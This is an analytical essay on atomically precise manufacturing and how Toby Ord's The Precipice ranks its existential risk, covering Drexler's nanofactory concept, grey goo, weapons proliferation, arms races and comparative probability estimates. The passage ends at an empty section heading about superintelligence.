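# Toby Ord on atomically precise manufacturing in The Precipice

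## What atomically precise manufacturing is and where the idea came from

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a proposed technology in which nanoscale machines would build large objects from molecular parts, putting each part where a computer file specifies. No one has yet built such a system. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler outlined the idea in 1981 and developed it in two influential books over the next decade. From the beginning he presented it as a source of both great wealth and great danger, which is why it entered the literature on threats to human survival. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) discusses it briefly in *The Precipice*, in a survey of the ways humanity could lose its future.

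### From data file to finished object

Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, published *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* in 2015. It describes atomically precise manufacturing as a technology that would take a data file and some common raw materials and assemble very small parts with atomic precision into an object large enough to see and handle.

Drexler gave more detail in an interview the same year, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015). He said the raw material, or feedstock, would consist of simple, cheap molecules containing elements such as carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. The data file would specify what to build, as it does for a 3D printer. A "nanofactory" the size of a desktop appliance or larger would contain arrays of tiny devices, with their own motors and gearboxes, that would hold reactive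 molecules and steer them together so that they bond at a chosen spot. Ordinary chemistry lacks this control because molecules in a liquid drift about and react wherever they collide. Larger devices would then join the resulting small blocks into bigger components, and so on up to the finished product.

Drexler uses simple arithmetic to argue that such a factory could be fast. A conveyor moving at 10 centimetres per second, with parts one nanometre (a billionth of a metre) apart, delivers 100 million parts every second. Drexler divides that figure by 100 to allow for the rest of the machinery, which leaves a million operations per second for each device. At that rate, he estimates, a nanofactory about a metre across could make the parts for another one in roughly 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes, provided it has enough energy and cooling. These are calculations about a machine that does not exist,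 but the ability of one factory to make the next is central to both the proposal and the worries about it.

The factory could make only what its programming language can describe. For efficiency, each mechanism inside it would handle one particular kind of molecule, so making a wide range of goods would require many different mechanisms. Drexler still expects that such products could match the performance of anything modern industry makes, and in many cases exceed it.

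### What the term leaves out

"Nanotechnology" is a much broader term than APM. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, defines it as the understanding and control of matter at dimensions of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. That definition includes carbon nanotubes, DNA origami and scanning tunnelling microscopes. Open Philanthropy does not count any of these as APM because none allows programmable manufacturing of macroscopic structures.

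Carbon nanotubes, DNA origami and the scanning tunnelling microscope all fall short of APM. A carbon nanotube is a material and doesn't make anything. In DNA origami, strands of DNA fold themselves in solution into a three-dimensional shape that a designer has chosen, but the shape is tiny. The scanning tunnelling microscope comes closest to the popular image of the technology, because IBM researchers used one to spell out the company's name in individual atoms. But they placed the atoms one at a time on a flat surface, which is a long way from producing an object that anyone could pick up. DNA nanotechnology and microscopes of this family may still be steps towards APM, and specialists disagree about which is the better route.

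Drexler contributed to the confusion of names by using "nanotechnology" and "molecular technology" interchangeably for the new style of building in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2023), a later edition of his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Materials scientists then adopted "nanotechnology" for much more modest work. Drexler later complained in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, an essay in the newsletter AI Prospects, that the word "got hijacked" to fund research on inert nanomaterials.

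APM also differs subtly from molecular nanotechnology, the older name for Drexler's programme, because it does not include the concept of a universal assembler, as Drexler explained in a 2015 interview with Open Philanthropy. His 1986 book describes "assemblers", microscopic programmable devices that add a few atoms at a time to a workpiece, in almost any stable pattern, and that can build more assemblers. The section that introduces them is headed "Universal Assemblers", and many readers thought he was promising a machine that could make anything. In the interview, Drexler said he had never meant that assemblers were universal in the strong sense in which a Turing machine, the idealised computer of mathematical theory, is universal. He pointed out that the book itself denies that they could build everything that could exist. The book does repeatedly qualify its claims with "almost" and "virtually",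 but the chapter's promise of almost anything the laws of nature allow invited the stronger reading.

The design also changed, from swarms of microscopic self-copying assemblers to a nanofactory about the size of a microwave oven. According to Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, a history by the organisation that Drexler co-founded, later analysis by Drexler and others showed that the swarms were far from the most efficient way to do the job. Drexler also disowned the phrase "atom by atom". In the AI Prospects essay, he explains that nothing in such a machine would need to pick up single atoms. The machine would constrain the motion of reactive molecules and let ordinary chemical bonds form between them. Objections to free-roaming assemblers, or to tiny fingers that grip atoms, may therefore not apply to the nanofactory, which needs its own defence.

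### The argument from living cells

That defence begins with biology. In a 1959 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman had imagined machines that build smaller machines, and so on down to the scale of molecules. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed starting at the molecular scale instead, because cells already contain working machinery of that size. He matched parts of ordinary machines with parts of living things: microtubules for struts, collagen for cables, the bacterial flagellum's rotary motor for motors, the binding sites of enzymes for clamps, and the genetic system for the stored program that controls a machine tool.

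The most important example in this argument is the ribosome, a cell structure made of protein and RNA that joins amino acids into a protein in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. Drexler takes it as proof that molecular machines can follow a program and build complex molecules. Cells are also counterexamples to several general objections. Heat makes molecules shake, yet some cells copy their DNA with less than one error in 100 billion operations because their enzymes check and correct the copy. Radiation breaks chemical bonds, yet cells keep working for years by repairing and replacing damaged parts.

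Chemists with no stake in Drexler's programme describe the cell in similar terms. Kay and Leigh (2015), in *Rise of the Molecular Machines*, call molecular motors and machines central to almost every biological process. Nature also has precedents for one molecule moving another into position. *Site-to-site peptide transport on a molecular platform using a small-molecule robotic arm* cites two enzymes, fatty acid synthase and polyketide synthase, that pass a tethered molecule from one working site to the next, which keeps it from mixing with the molecules around it.

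From here to a nanofactory is a longer step, and the 1981 paper is helpfully explicit about what the step requires. Anyone who denies that advanced molecular machinery is feasible, Drexler argues, must maintain one of three things:

1. that people will never learn to design proteins;
2. that complex machines cannot consist of proteins;
3. that protein machines cannot build a second generation of machines out of something tougher.

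Drexler answered the first objection by arguing that an engineer has an easier task than a scientist trying to predict how every natural protein folds. The engineer can choose the few sequences that fold predictably from an astronomical number of possible ones. Progress in protein design has since shown that he was right. Any cell contains counterexamples to the second objection. Cells offer no counterexample to the third, so Drexler draws on synthetic chemistry. He argues that chemists already make a great variety of rigid structures, and that a machine that could choose the exact site of each reaction should be able to make more.

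"No cell, for example, makes diamond fiber," Drexler concedes. He explains that evolution moves by small changes, and an organism cannot shut down its protein-making system while it installs a better one. By the same reasoning, we can learn little about wheels from their absence in nature. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the absence of assemblers in nature as evidence that they are impossible, but it is not evidence that stiff machines of this kind would work.

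MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* explains that a molecular arm must be extremely stiff to hold its position against constant thermal motion, and that diamond is the stiffest material available. Proteins are floppy by comparison. They also work in water, whose random motion carries molecules to where they need to go and turns them until they fit. A dry factory would need machinery to do all this.

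Drexler proposes crossing the gap in stages. In the interview with Open Philanthropy, he described a first device that would assemble itself from biological molecules and work in solution, rather like a 3D printer. Light-controlled motors would move its head in steps of about a nanometre. The head would uncover chosen sites on a surface, where building blocks floating in the liquid would attach. This printer would be too flexible to position small molecules accurately, but it could help to make a stiffer successor. At an intermediate stage, machinery would control a molecule's position while random motion rotated it into place. Drexler sees a trade-off along this route, because soft systems are fairly easy to make but difficult to design, while stiff systems are easy to design but so far impossible to make.

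The biological argument is weakest on the step from wet to dry systems, which he has not written about extensively. Richard Jones, a physicist whom Open Philanthropy consulted, doubted that soft machines could lead to hard ones, though he could not rule it out. The same review quotes the judgement that biological machines are a proof of concept for "roughly analogous, although not completely analogous" capabilities, which seems about right. Cells show that matter can build complex molecules under programmed control, but it remains open whether a dry factory of diamond-like parts can do the same, and whether anyone can build such a factory starting from protein.

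### Drexler's books and the Foresight Institute

Drexler wrote the 1981 paper at the Space Systems Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It is mostly about chemistry, but near the end he says that people concerned with humanity's long-range future must consider both the "opportunities and dangers" of the technology. Five years later, he brought that idea to a general audience in *Engines of Creation*, writing that with assemblers "we will be able to remake our world or destroy it." He expected the developments within ten to fifty years, and warned that waiting to see might lead to many millions of deaths and perhaps end life on Earth. The book discussed new weapons and the runaway replicators that became known as grey goo.

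*Nanosystems*, a technical book published in 1992, grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (Drexler 1991). The thesis assembled methods for analysing mechanical systems with nanometre-scale moving parts and applied them to computers and manufacturing. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that in *Engines* he had tried to estimate the outer limit of what could become possible after many generations of machines had built better machines, and had accepted a looser standard of proof. *Nanosystems* argued more conservatively, for a smaller range of materials and products, and drew on physics and known chemistry as well as the example of the cell.

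Its claims were still very large. They included positioning reactive molecules to about a tenth of a nanometre, assembling a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), and building production systems that could double the stock of capital equipment in the same time. Open Philanthropy reproduced the full list of claims and admitted that it did not fully understand the meaning or significance of many of them.

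Christine Peterson and Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, the year *Engines* was published, to pursue the book's theme of securing the benefits of emerging technologies while avoiding harm from careless use, malicious use or unintended consequences. Its early work both promoted the technology and addressed its risks. According to *1989*, the institute's account of its first nanotechnology conference, 150 invited participants heard Drexler present a design for an assembler and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle speak on how to control self-replicating systems. Other speakers asked whether society would be wise enough to use the technology responsibly.

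### The place of APM in *The Precipice*

Ord, who approaches the subject from moral philosophy, defines existential risks as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the clearest case, but an unrecoverable worldwide collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia would also count. The definition deliberately excludes many terrible outcomes, including a new dark age that eventually ends. A manufacturing technology that could make wars far deadlier would therefore qualify only if it threatened a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

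The book has three parts, which cover what is at stake, the risks, and what to do about them. Ord (2020) divides the second part into three chapters. "Natural Risks" covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanic eruptions and stellar explosions. "Anthropogenic Risks" covers dangers that people have already created, namely nuclear weapons, climate change and other environmental damage. "Future Risks" covers pandemics, unaligned artificial intelligence and dystopian scenarios, and ends with a section called "Other Risks". Ord discusses APM in this last chapter.

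## How Ord thinks the technology could endanger humanity

In July 2021, the year after the book came out, Spencer Greenberg, host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, asked Ord which technological risks he wanted to discuss besides engineered pandemics and AI. Ord brought up nanotechnology, though he did not expect the danger to arise in the next 50 years. He said that from the top of a tall building you might see engineered pandemics on the horizon, and possibly AI, but you might have to climb a tall mountain to see the risks of nanotechnology.

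Ord described the benefits much as Drexler does, saying that someone with a nanofactory could download a laptop design, perhaps a free one, and print it, so the design would be the only real cost. "One of the problems with the dream is, again, proliferation," he added, because the same factory could also print weapons of mass destruction.

### Grey goo

Greenberg asked whether the risk was something like grey goo, in which self-replicating machines consume the living world to make more of themselves. Ord agreed that this was the possibility people had discussed most, and he thought it had some merit. Tiny self-replicating systems can flourish, as bacteria do. Engineers might build others from materials that evolution cannot use, and some of these might outcompete natural organisms. But Ord asked why anyone would build them. He cited Drexler's view that there is little reason to, since the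 benefits come from large machines with microscopic manipulators inside.

Much of the fear comes from how quickly self-copying machines could multiply. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix, who co-founded the think tank Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, says that a factory able to copy itself in a day could yield a billion factories in a month. Thirty doublings give slightly more than a billion. But a desktop factory can keep doubling only while someone supplies it with feedstock and energy, whereas a replicator in the wild would have to find its own.

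Phoenix lists what someone building grey goo would need. They would have to shrink the factory and the equipment that processes its feedstock, and make them mobile. Each machine would need a small, efficient computer and a system for harvesting materials, and would have to be too small to clean up easily. A desktop factory that runs on supplied chemicals needs hardly any of this. This helps explain why Drexler told Open Philanthropy that grey goo could not happen by accident and would take deliberate design.

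In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe two ways designers could make an accident even less likely. In a "broadcast architecture", the machine receives its instructions from outside instead of carrying a complete program for copying itself. In a "vitamin architecture", it depends on a material that it cannot make or find in the environment. In either case, an escaped machine would almost certainly be unable to reproduce.

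None of this would stop someone who wanted to make grey goo. Drexler and Phoenix accept that runaway replicators are physically possible, and Phoenix thinks someone will probably try to build them eventually. They give the scenario less attention because they think other dangers from APM are more likely and would come first. Jones, the physicist who doubted the route from soft machines to hard ones, and Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, also considered grey goo a distant and perhaps unlikely possibility.

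I find the reply convincing about accidents but less so about malice. Phoenix points out that grey goo would serve no practical purpose, but that would not deter someone who wanted to kill everyone. Such a person would probably have easier weapons available, though, by the time grey goo became feasible. *Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book that the Foresight Institute hosts online, had already drawn a similar contrast, describing accidents as apparently manageable and deliberate abuse as the "far greater problem".

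### The argument from cheap weapons

Greenberg then suggested that the technology might instead make other risks worse, for example by making nuclear weapons easier to build. Ord called that "the better way to look at it". Today only superpowers may have the power to destroy the world, through nuclear war. Ord worried that APM could put that level of power in the hands of even small terrorist groups. His argument has four premises:

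1. APM would make highly destructive weapons cheap and easy to produce.
2. Access to the technology would spread.
3. A larger pool of users is more likely to include someone who would attempt mass destruction.
4. Defences and controls might fail to stop that person.

In support of the first premise, Open Philanthropy says that nanofactories could make a wide range of products, including more nanofactories. It adds that they could build prototypes on the spot, so weapons designers could test and improve their work faster. Open Philanthropy guessed that new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium would be among the most worrying products. Phoenix's examples include mosquito-like machines that deliver a deadly substance.

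All this assumes a mature nanofactory. In *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (2008), Phoenix and Treder say that most nanoscale technologies do not appear to pose significant global catastrophic risks. Their concern is with molecular manufacturing, another name for APM. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) describes a "stark disconnect" between speculative visions of the technology, such as self-replicating nanobots, and its current practical applications.

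Even a mature nanofactory could not turn carbon into uranium or make plutonium from ordinary feedstock, because it would rearrange atoms by making and breaking chemical bonds, which leaves their nuclei unchanged. Ord anticipated part of this objection. He said that uranium is not especially rare in the Earth's crust and that the main difficulty is separating out the right isotope, the form of the element with the right atomic weight. A nanofactory could print the machines that do the separating.

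That answer is correct, but it understates how much material a bomb-maker would have to move. Average rock contains roughly three grams of uranium per tonne, and less than one per cent of that is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as potentially enough for one weapon. A group would have to process more than a million tonnes of average rock to get that much, even if it wasted nothing. Using ore with 0.1 per cent uranium would reduce the figure to about 3,500 tonnes, which is still a mining operation that outsiders might notice. A state with a stockpile of uranium would not face this obstacle, and neither would anyone making drones or pathogens, which consist largely of common elements.

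### A larger pool of users

Ord's support for the second and third premises comes mainly from biotechnology. In *Future risks*, the chapter of *The Precipice* that also discusses APM, Ord (2020) warns about the democratisation of biotechnology, the spread of its tools and knowledge from a few experts to many people. His examples in the interview were CRISPR, a method of editing genes, and gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. He said that students in science competitions were using each one only two years after the world's leading experts first developed it. People who want to destroy everyone are rare, but a growing pool of users will eventually include one.

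Some invented figures show how strongly the size of the pool matters. Suppose that one user in a million would attempt mass destruction. The expected number of attempts is the number of users multiplied by that probability:

- With 1,000 users, it is 0.001, and the chance of at least one attempt is about 0.1 per cent.
- With 10 million users, it is 10, and at least one attempt is almost certain, provided the users act independently.

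The fourth premise matters just as much. If controls stopped 99 per cent of attempts, the larger pool would still produce an average of 0.1 successful attacks, which means roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one. Controls would have to stop 99.99 per cent to lower that average to 0.001.

The one-in-a-million figure could be far too high. Phoenix himself pointed out that people have not pursued many of the dangerous uses of biotechnology, and that gasoline might once have sounded scary, although its incendiary uses never became a major threat. Most people who want to do harm also lack the skill or patience to do it on a large scale. APM might make those limits matter less. If the factory does the building, an attacker needs only a working design, which people can copy as easily as any other file. Someone would still have to develop and test the original design.

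The parallel with biotechnology is also imperfect because a pathogen can spread from person to person after a single release, while the damage from most printed weapons would be limited by how many there are. An attacker would need a great many of them, along with the energy and materials to make them, unless the factory produced a pathogen or a replicator.

### If only states have the technology

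Governments might keep nanofactories to themselves, much as they restrict the materials for nuclear weapons. Few people would then be able to use them, and the main danger would be war.

In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Treder (2005) argues that two things have prevented a third world war: mutually assured destruction, in which each side can devastate the other even after being attacked, and countries' dependence on trade with one another. He expects APM to undermine both. Countries that could make their own goods from local materials would have less reason to stay on good terms. They could also stockpile weapons with little outward sign, and other governments would not know how much more they could quickly produce. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, take a large industrial effort that other countries can track.

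Phoenix, who founded the think tank with Treder, adds that a country with a sufficient lead in APM might gain a decisive military advantage, because its supply of new weapons could grow exponentially. If factories copied themselves in a day, as in his example, a country that started a week before its rival would have 128 times as many factories until one side ran short of materials or energy. Fear of falling behind could set off an arms race. It might also tempt the leading country to strike first, wreck its rival's technological base or impose what Phoenix calls "massively intrusive surveillance" to stop the rival from catching up.

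Materials would quickly run short, though. A billion factories weighing ten kilograms each would take ten million tonnes of material before they made any weapons. A country that already had nuclear missiles on hidden submarines could also still retaliate unless the attacker could find and destroy all the submarines.

I am less persuaded by the argument about trade. Cheap solar power and local manufacturing would remove some reasons for war as well as some reasons for peace, since countries would no longer need to compete for oil. Treder raises this possibility but gives it little weight. He also concedes that uncertainty about an enemy's strength could make governments more cautious. In 2005 he warned that the two safeguards might fail "in the very near future", and more than twenty years later nobody has a nanofactory. But the argument about hidden production and first strikes does not depend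 on the date or on the claim about trade.

Ord was interested in small groups, but he also said APM would empower "all kinds of nations and groups", and that the result could be a very unstable world. When discussing biological weapons, he said that states generally would not want to kill everyone but might do so anyway.

### Defences and controls

Ord warned that the world would become very unstable if offensive technologies dominated defensive ones, and he hoped that defence might somehow gain the edge. Phoenix thought attack would be much easier than defence because of the scale, quantity and variety of weapons that nanofactories could produce. A defender must prepare for many weapons and targets, while an attacker need only choose one of each.

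*Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests on the other side that medical advances from APM could make the world more resilient to pandemics. It adds that APM might reduce the risk from nuclear arms if states turned to defensive weapons, or to weapons that are more useful in war but less dangerous to humanity as a whole. Both sides are guessing about weapons that nobody has designed. I don't think the general claim that attack would win is secure enough to justify much confidence in the fourth premise, but the premise is only that defences might fail.

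Another approach, which Drexler suggested to Open Philanthropy, is to build nanofactories that could make only a restricted range of products, excluding weapons. This fits his description of a factory in which each mechanism handles one kind of molecule. A factory without the right mechanisms could not make a forbidden product, whatever file a user loaded. But the list of products would also have to exclude unrestricted nanofactories and their parts. Dual-use goods would be harder to handle, since a drone that delivers medicine can also deliver poison. Someone would also have to make every manufacturer in the world adopt the limits.

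Governments could instead ban the technology. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy called for people to give up work on nanotechnology, robotics and genetics because of the danger to human survival. Treder replied that it would be almost impossible to prevent development everywhere, and that a ban would sacrifice huge benefits, including clean water and relief from poverty. Ord seems to have sympathised with both positions. When Greenberg asked whether it was good that the field had not moved faster, Ord said he had "very mixed feelings" (the transcript attributes the reply to a "Josh", but it is evidently Ord's). He was glad not to have an extra risk to worry about, but thought we were presumably missing out on many benefits.

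Controls against terrorists can also conflict with efforts to prevent an arms race. Phoenix compared a secret government programme with open development by hobbyists and academics, and reversed his earlier position to favour open development. He expected it to be more gradual, less military and less likely to give one country a dangerous lead. But it would also put the tools in more hands, which is the danger described in Ord's second and third premises. Phoenix recognised this problem and wanted a group of experts to examine whether the technology was too dangerous to develop openly.

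### From mass destruction to existential catastrophe

A terrorist attack with a printed nuclear weapon would be horrific but not by itself an existential catastrophe, because Ord's definition requires the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. In the same interview, he gave reasons to think such destruction is hard to bring about. Civilisation arose independently at least five times after the last ice age, which is some evidence that survivors could rebuild it. He also noted many of the disasters people worry about would leave the Earth more habitable than Mars, where he thinks we might have a self-sustaining base within a century.

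The argument from cheap weapons therefore needs a further step. Attacks might come so often, from so many groups, that civilisation could never recover. A single group might release something that spreads by itself, such as an engineered pathogen. Or a war between states with nanofactories might kill nearly everyone. Ord did not describe any of these scenarios in the interview, and spoke only of instability.

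The technology could also lead to an existential catastrophe without mass killing. Ord counts an inescapable totalitarian regime as such a catastrophe, and a government trying to prevent every misuse of nanofactories might need to watch everyone who could get one.

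## Why Ord ranks it below AI and engineered pandemics

In *The Precipice*, Ord roughly estimates the probability that various dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He gives no separate estimate for APM and instead includes nanotechnology in a pooled category, "other anthropogenic risks". He puts the total risk from all sources at 1 in 6, a figure that 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* also reports. Unaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose goals conflict with human values, is at the top of his list.

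| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Other anthropogenic risks, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
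| All sources | 1 in 6 | 17 |

The separate risks add up to about 19 per cent. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18 per cent, because adding the risks counts futures with two catastrophes twice. Both figures are close to 1 in 6, and AI makes up more than half of the sum. Ord warns that the numbers are not completely objective and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

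### What the 1 in 50 covers

Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) lists five kinds of risk in the pool: dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes from planets that people explore, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. Ord does not divide the 2 per cent among them, so APM's share could be anywhere from almost nothing to the full 2 per cent. Even the full 2 per cent would rank below engineered pandemics and well below AI on his figures.

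Splitting the pool's 2 per cent equally would give each of the five risks 0.4 per cent, or 1 in 250, which is four times Ord's figure for nuclear war. Ord may not have intended anything like an equal split, but at least one of the five must reach 0.4 per cent for the total to reach 2 per cent. Aird tentatively suggests that dystopian scenarios and nanotechnology are the larger ones. Because the whole pool is twenty times the figure for nuclear war, APM would outrank nuclear war if it made up more than a twentieth of the pool.

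In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk, Ord gave one reason for his low figure for nuclear war: with current arsenals, there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war to human extinction. Nuclear weapons exist and nanofactories do not, but a likely disaster that humanity would survive can pose less existential risk than an unlikely one that it would not survive.

Ord's ranking of APM below engineered pandemics is less certain than his ranking of it below AI. His estimates could be off by a factor of 3, so the risk from the pool that includes APM could be as high as 6 per cent and the risk from engineered pandemics as low as 1.1 per cent. Aird found even a factor of 3 surprisingly narrow for estimates of this kind.

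Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong ranked the risks differently. In 2015 they estimated the chance of extinction or permanent collapse within a century at 0.01 per cent for nanotechnology, 0.005 per cent for nuclear war and 0.0001 per cent for synthetic biology, according to a database of published estimates (Aird, 2020). Their figure for nanotechnology is a hundred times their figure for synthetic biology, but only one two-hundredth of Ord's pooled figure.

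### Whether a speculative risk is a smaller one

Ord ranks APM low because he regards it as more speculative than AI or advanced biotechnology, and in the 2021 interview he said he did not expect the danger within 50 years. The arguments about funding, early warning and the order in which technologies arrive come from other people.

A technology can be speculative because it may never arrive, or because people know little about what it would do. Only doubt about its arrival directly lowers the risk, and ignorance about its effects may even raise it.

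Ord reasons this way about climate change. In the 2024 talk, he explained that when he wrote the book, scientists expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance of more. Much of the existential risk came from that chance of greater warming, and the risk fell when the UN's climate panel narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C. Ord also gives unforeseen risks 1 in 30, the same as engineered pandemics. That category may cover a great many dangers, but nobody can describe them, so he does not treat poor understanding alone as a reason for a low number. The case for ranking APM low therefore depends mainly on how likely it is to arrive this century.

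### Snodin's estimates

Ben Snodin, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, published some of the few numerical estimates of that likelihood. Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, considers "advanced nanotechnology", a category that includes APM and any other nanoscale machinery with similar manufacturing power. He gives separate figures for a world in which transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, has not come first:

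- The chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle is 20 to 70 per cent.
- If it is possible, the median date of arrival is about 2110.
- The chance that it arrives by 2040 is 4 to 5 per cent.
- The chance that it arrives by 2040 and before transformative AI is 1 to 2 per cent.

Snodin had a relevant doctorate and had spent the equivalent of about nine months on the subject, but he called his numbers "very made up and not stable". He was more doubtful about APM as Drexler describes it. He gave a 50 per cent chance that a complex system of very stiff, fast machines in a vacuum is possible. Assuming it is, he gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that it could make a wide range of excellent products for $1,000 a kilogram or less. Multiplying the two gives a 5 to 25 per cent chance of both.

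Snodin gives no probability of existential catastrophe, but his figures allow a rough comparison with Ord's. His median date of 2110 means a 50 per cent chance of arrival by then if the technology is possible, and so a 10 to 35 per cent chance overall. Ord's hundred years end at about the same time. For advanced nanotechnology to account for the full 2 per cent, its arrival would have to bring a 6 to 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe. To match nuclear war, it would have to bring only a 0.3 to 1 per cent chance. Doubts about feasibility and timing can therefore explain a figure well below the one for AI. But if Snodin's estimates are right, ranking the technology below nuclear war also requires believing that the world would almost certainly survive its arrival.

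The estimate for 2040 depends heavily on AI. Snodin multiplied a 16 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50 per cent chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then follow before 2040. He added the result, about 3 per cent, to the 1 to 2 per cent for a world without transformative AI. After four more years of rapid progress in AI, 16 per cent looks too low. Raising it to 60 per cent, for illustration, would increase the 3 per cent to 12. Early transformative AI would also leave more time for nanotechnology to follow, so the 40 per cent might have to rise too.

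One respondent to the essay thought Snodin's estimates were far too high and put the chance of the technology arriving by 2040 below 1 in 10,000. The respondent argued that a small number of researchers would need to make several breakthroughs in a row, with no profit motive or arms race to attract funding. Snodin agreed that the field was not on track, but replied that 99.99 per cent confidence is hard to justify because assumptions that seem solid are sometimes wrong.

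### What stands in the way

Scientists have neither refuted APM nor shown that it would work. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the idea at Congress's request. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it did not think they could reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of real systems. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence in peer-reviewed work that such machines were possible, but its criticism seems to concern the older idea of assemblers, not the nanofactory.

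Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, believed the method could work only with a limited range of materials. His view may be compatible with Drexler's, since Drexler also proposes a limited range.

The respondent who gave odds below 1 in 10,000 raised more detailed problems. Carbon nanotube bearings, among the best candidates, seem to have friction orders of magnitude worse than Drexler's numbers. Holding an arm's tip steady is of little use if the object being built wobbles relative to the arm. Moving parts are also hard to simulate for more than a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second), so designers cannot easily check on a computer whether a mechanism would run reliably. These objections mostly concern performance and range. The same respondent would not be surprised if machines could outproduce living cells a hundredfold at making the kinds of things cells make,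 but thought a general-purpose factory would be much harder.

Laboratory progress has been slow. Snodin guessed that researchers had come perhaps 10 per cent of the way to APM in 35 years. He noted that they had not got much better at moving atoms with scanning probe microscopes since IBM first did it in 1989. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* still described the technology in 2024 as being at an early stage, with applications in scattered specialist fields. In 2025 the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing published an account of one possible experimental route. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that hoped to build a factory from diamond-like parts, describes it as the first comprehensive account of such a route. It comes from advocates of the technology and is a plan for experiments, not a working device.

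Drexler argues in his AI Prospects essay that AI has unblocked progress. His case is strongest for the soft route, which starts with proteins. Ord recalled in the 2024 talk that when he wrote his book, biologists had determined the structures of about 50,000 proteins. DeepMind has since used its AI system AlphaFold to publish structures for 200 million. A designer who can predict how a protein will fold can discard bad designs before making anything.

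This help may not extend to the later stages. AlphaFold learned from a large dataset of known proteins, and no comparable dataset exists for stiff, diamond-like machine parts. For this reason, the sceptical respondent doubted that machine learning would contribute much. An AI system that could plan and run a whole programme of experiments would depend less on existing data, but it would still have to build and test physical devices.

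### Funding and early warning

80,000 Hours says that low investment in APM makes the issue less urgent. Snodin guessed in 2022 that developers were spending $10 million to $100 million a year on reasonably well-directed work, mostly with scanning probe microscopes, which he considered the less promising route. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative had a budget of more than $1.5 billion in 2015, but no focused programme to develop APM.

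Governments could change that quickly. Jones told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field. Another of Snodin's respondents, who had been involved in a nanotechnology start-up, guessed that an organisation as competent as the Apollo programme could succeed in under ten years with around a billion dollars. Either sum would be small for a major power that expected a military advantage. But Jones thought progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard. If so, money would help less than the other respondent supposed.

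Open Philanthropy's 2015 investigation offers a stronger reason to wait. It was brief and consisted mainly of conversations with Drexler, Jones, Moriarty, Marblestone and Phoenix. They thought that, barring a secret "Manhattan Project", someone watching the field closely would be extremely unlikely to be surprised by a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities. They disagreed about how plausible such a project was. Aird later pointed out that Open Philanthropy itself listed as an open question how confident anyone can be of a substantial gap between early signs of feasibility and the technology's use.

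A secret programme could develop several components at once and prepare designs in advance, which would shorten the final stage. Snodin thought that informed outsiders would probably still notice the programme, for example because the relevant academics would suddenly stop publishing. Outsiders might then know that a project existed, but not how close it was to success.

AI is a bigger problem for the argument. Snodin expected development to be long and visible, but he listed faster research with the help of AI among the main ways he could be wrong. He also noted that if advanced nanotechnology arrives within 20 years, progress will probably have been surprisingly fast. People would then have the least warning when they most needed it.

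A warning is also useless unless someone notices it and others act. Snodin estimated that the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, had devoted the equivalent of at most half a full-time person to atomically precise manufacturing over the five years before his essay. In his 2024 talk, Ord called Covid a warning shot, but said that spending on defences against future pandemics had been disappointingly weak in Britain and even worse in the United States.

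Early warning is a good reason to spend little on APM for now while keeping watch, but a weaker reason to expect no catastrophe over a whole century. Ord puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10 even though AI has come with plenty of warning.

### If superintelligence arrives first

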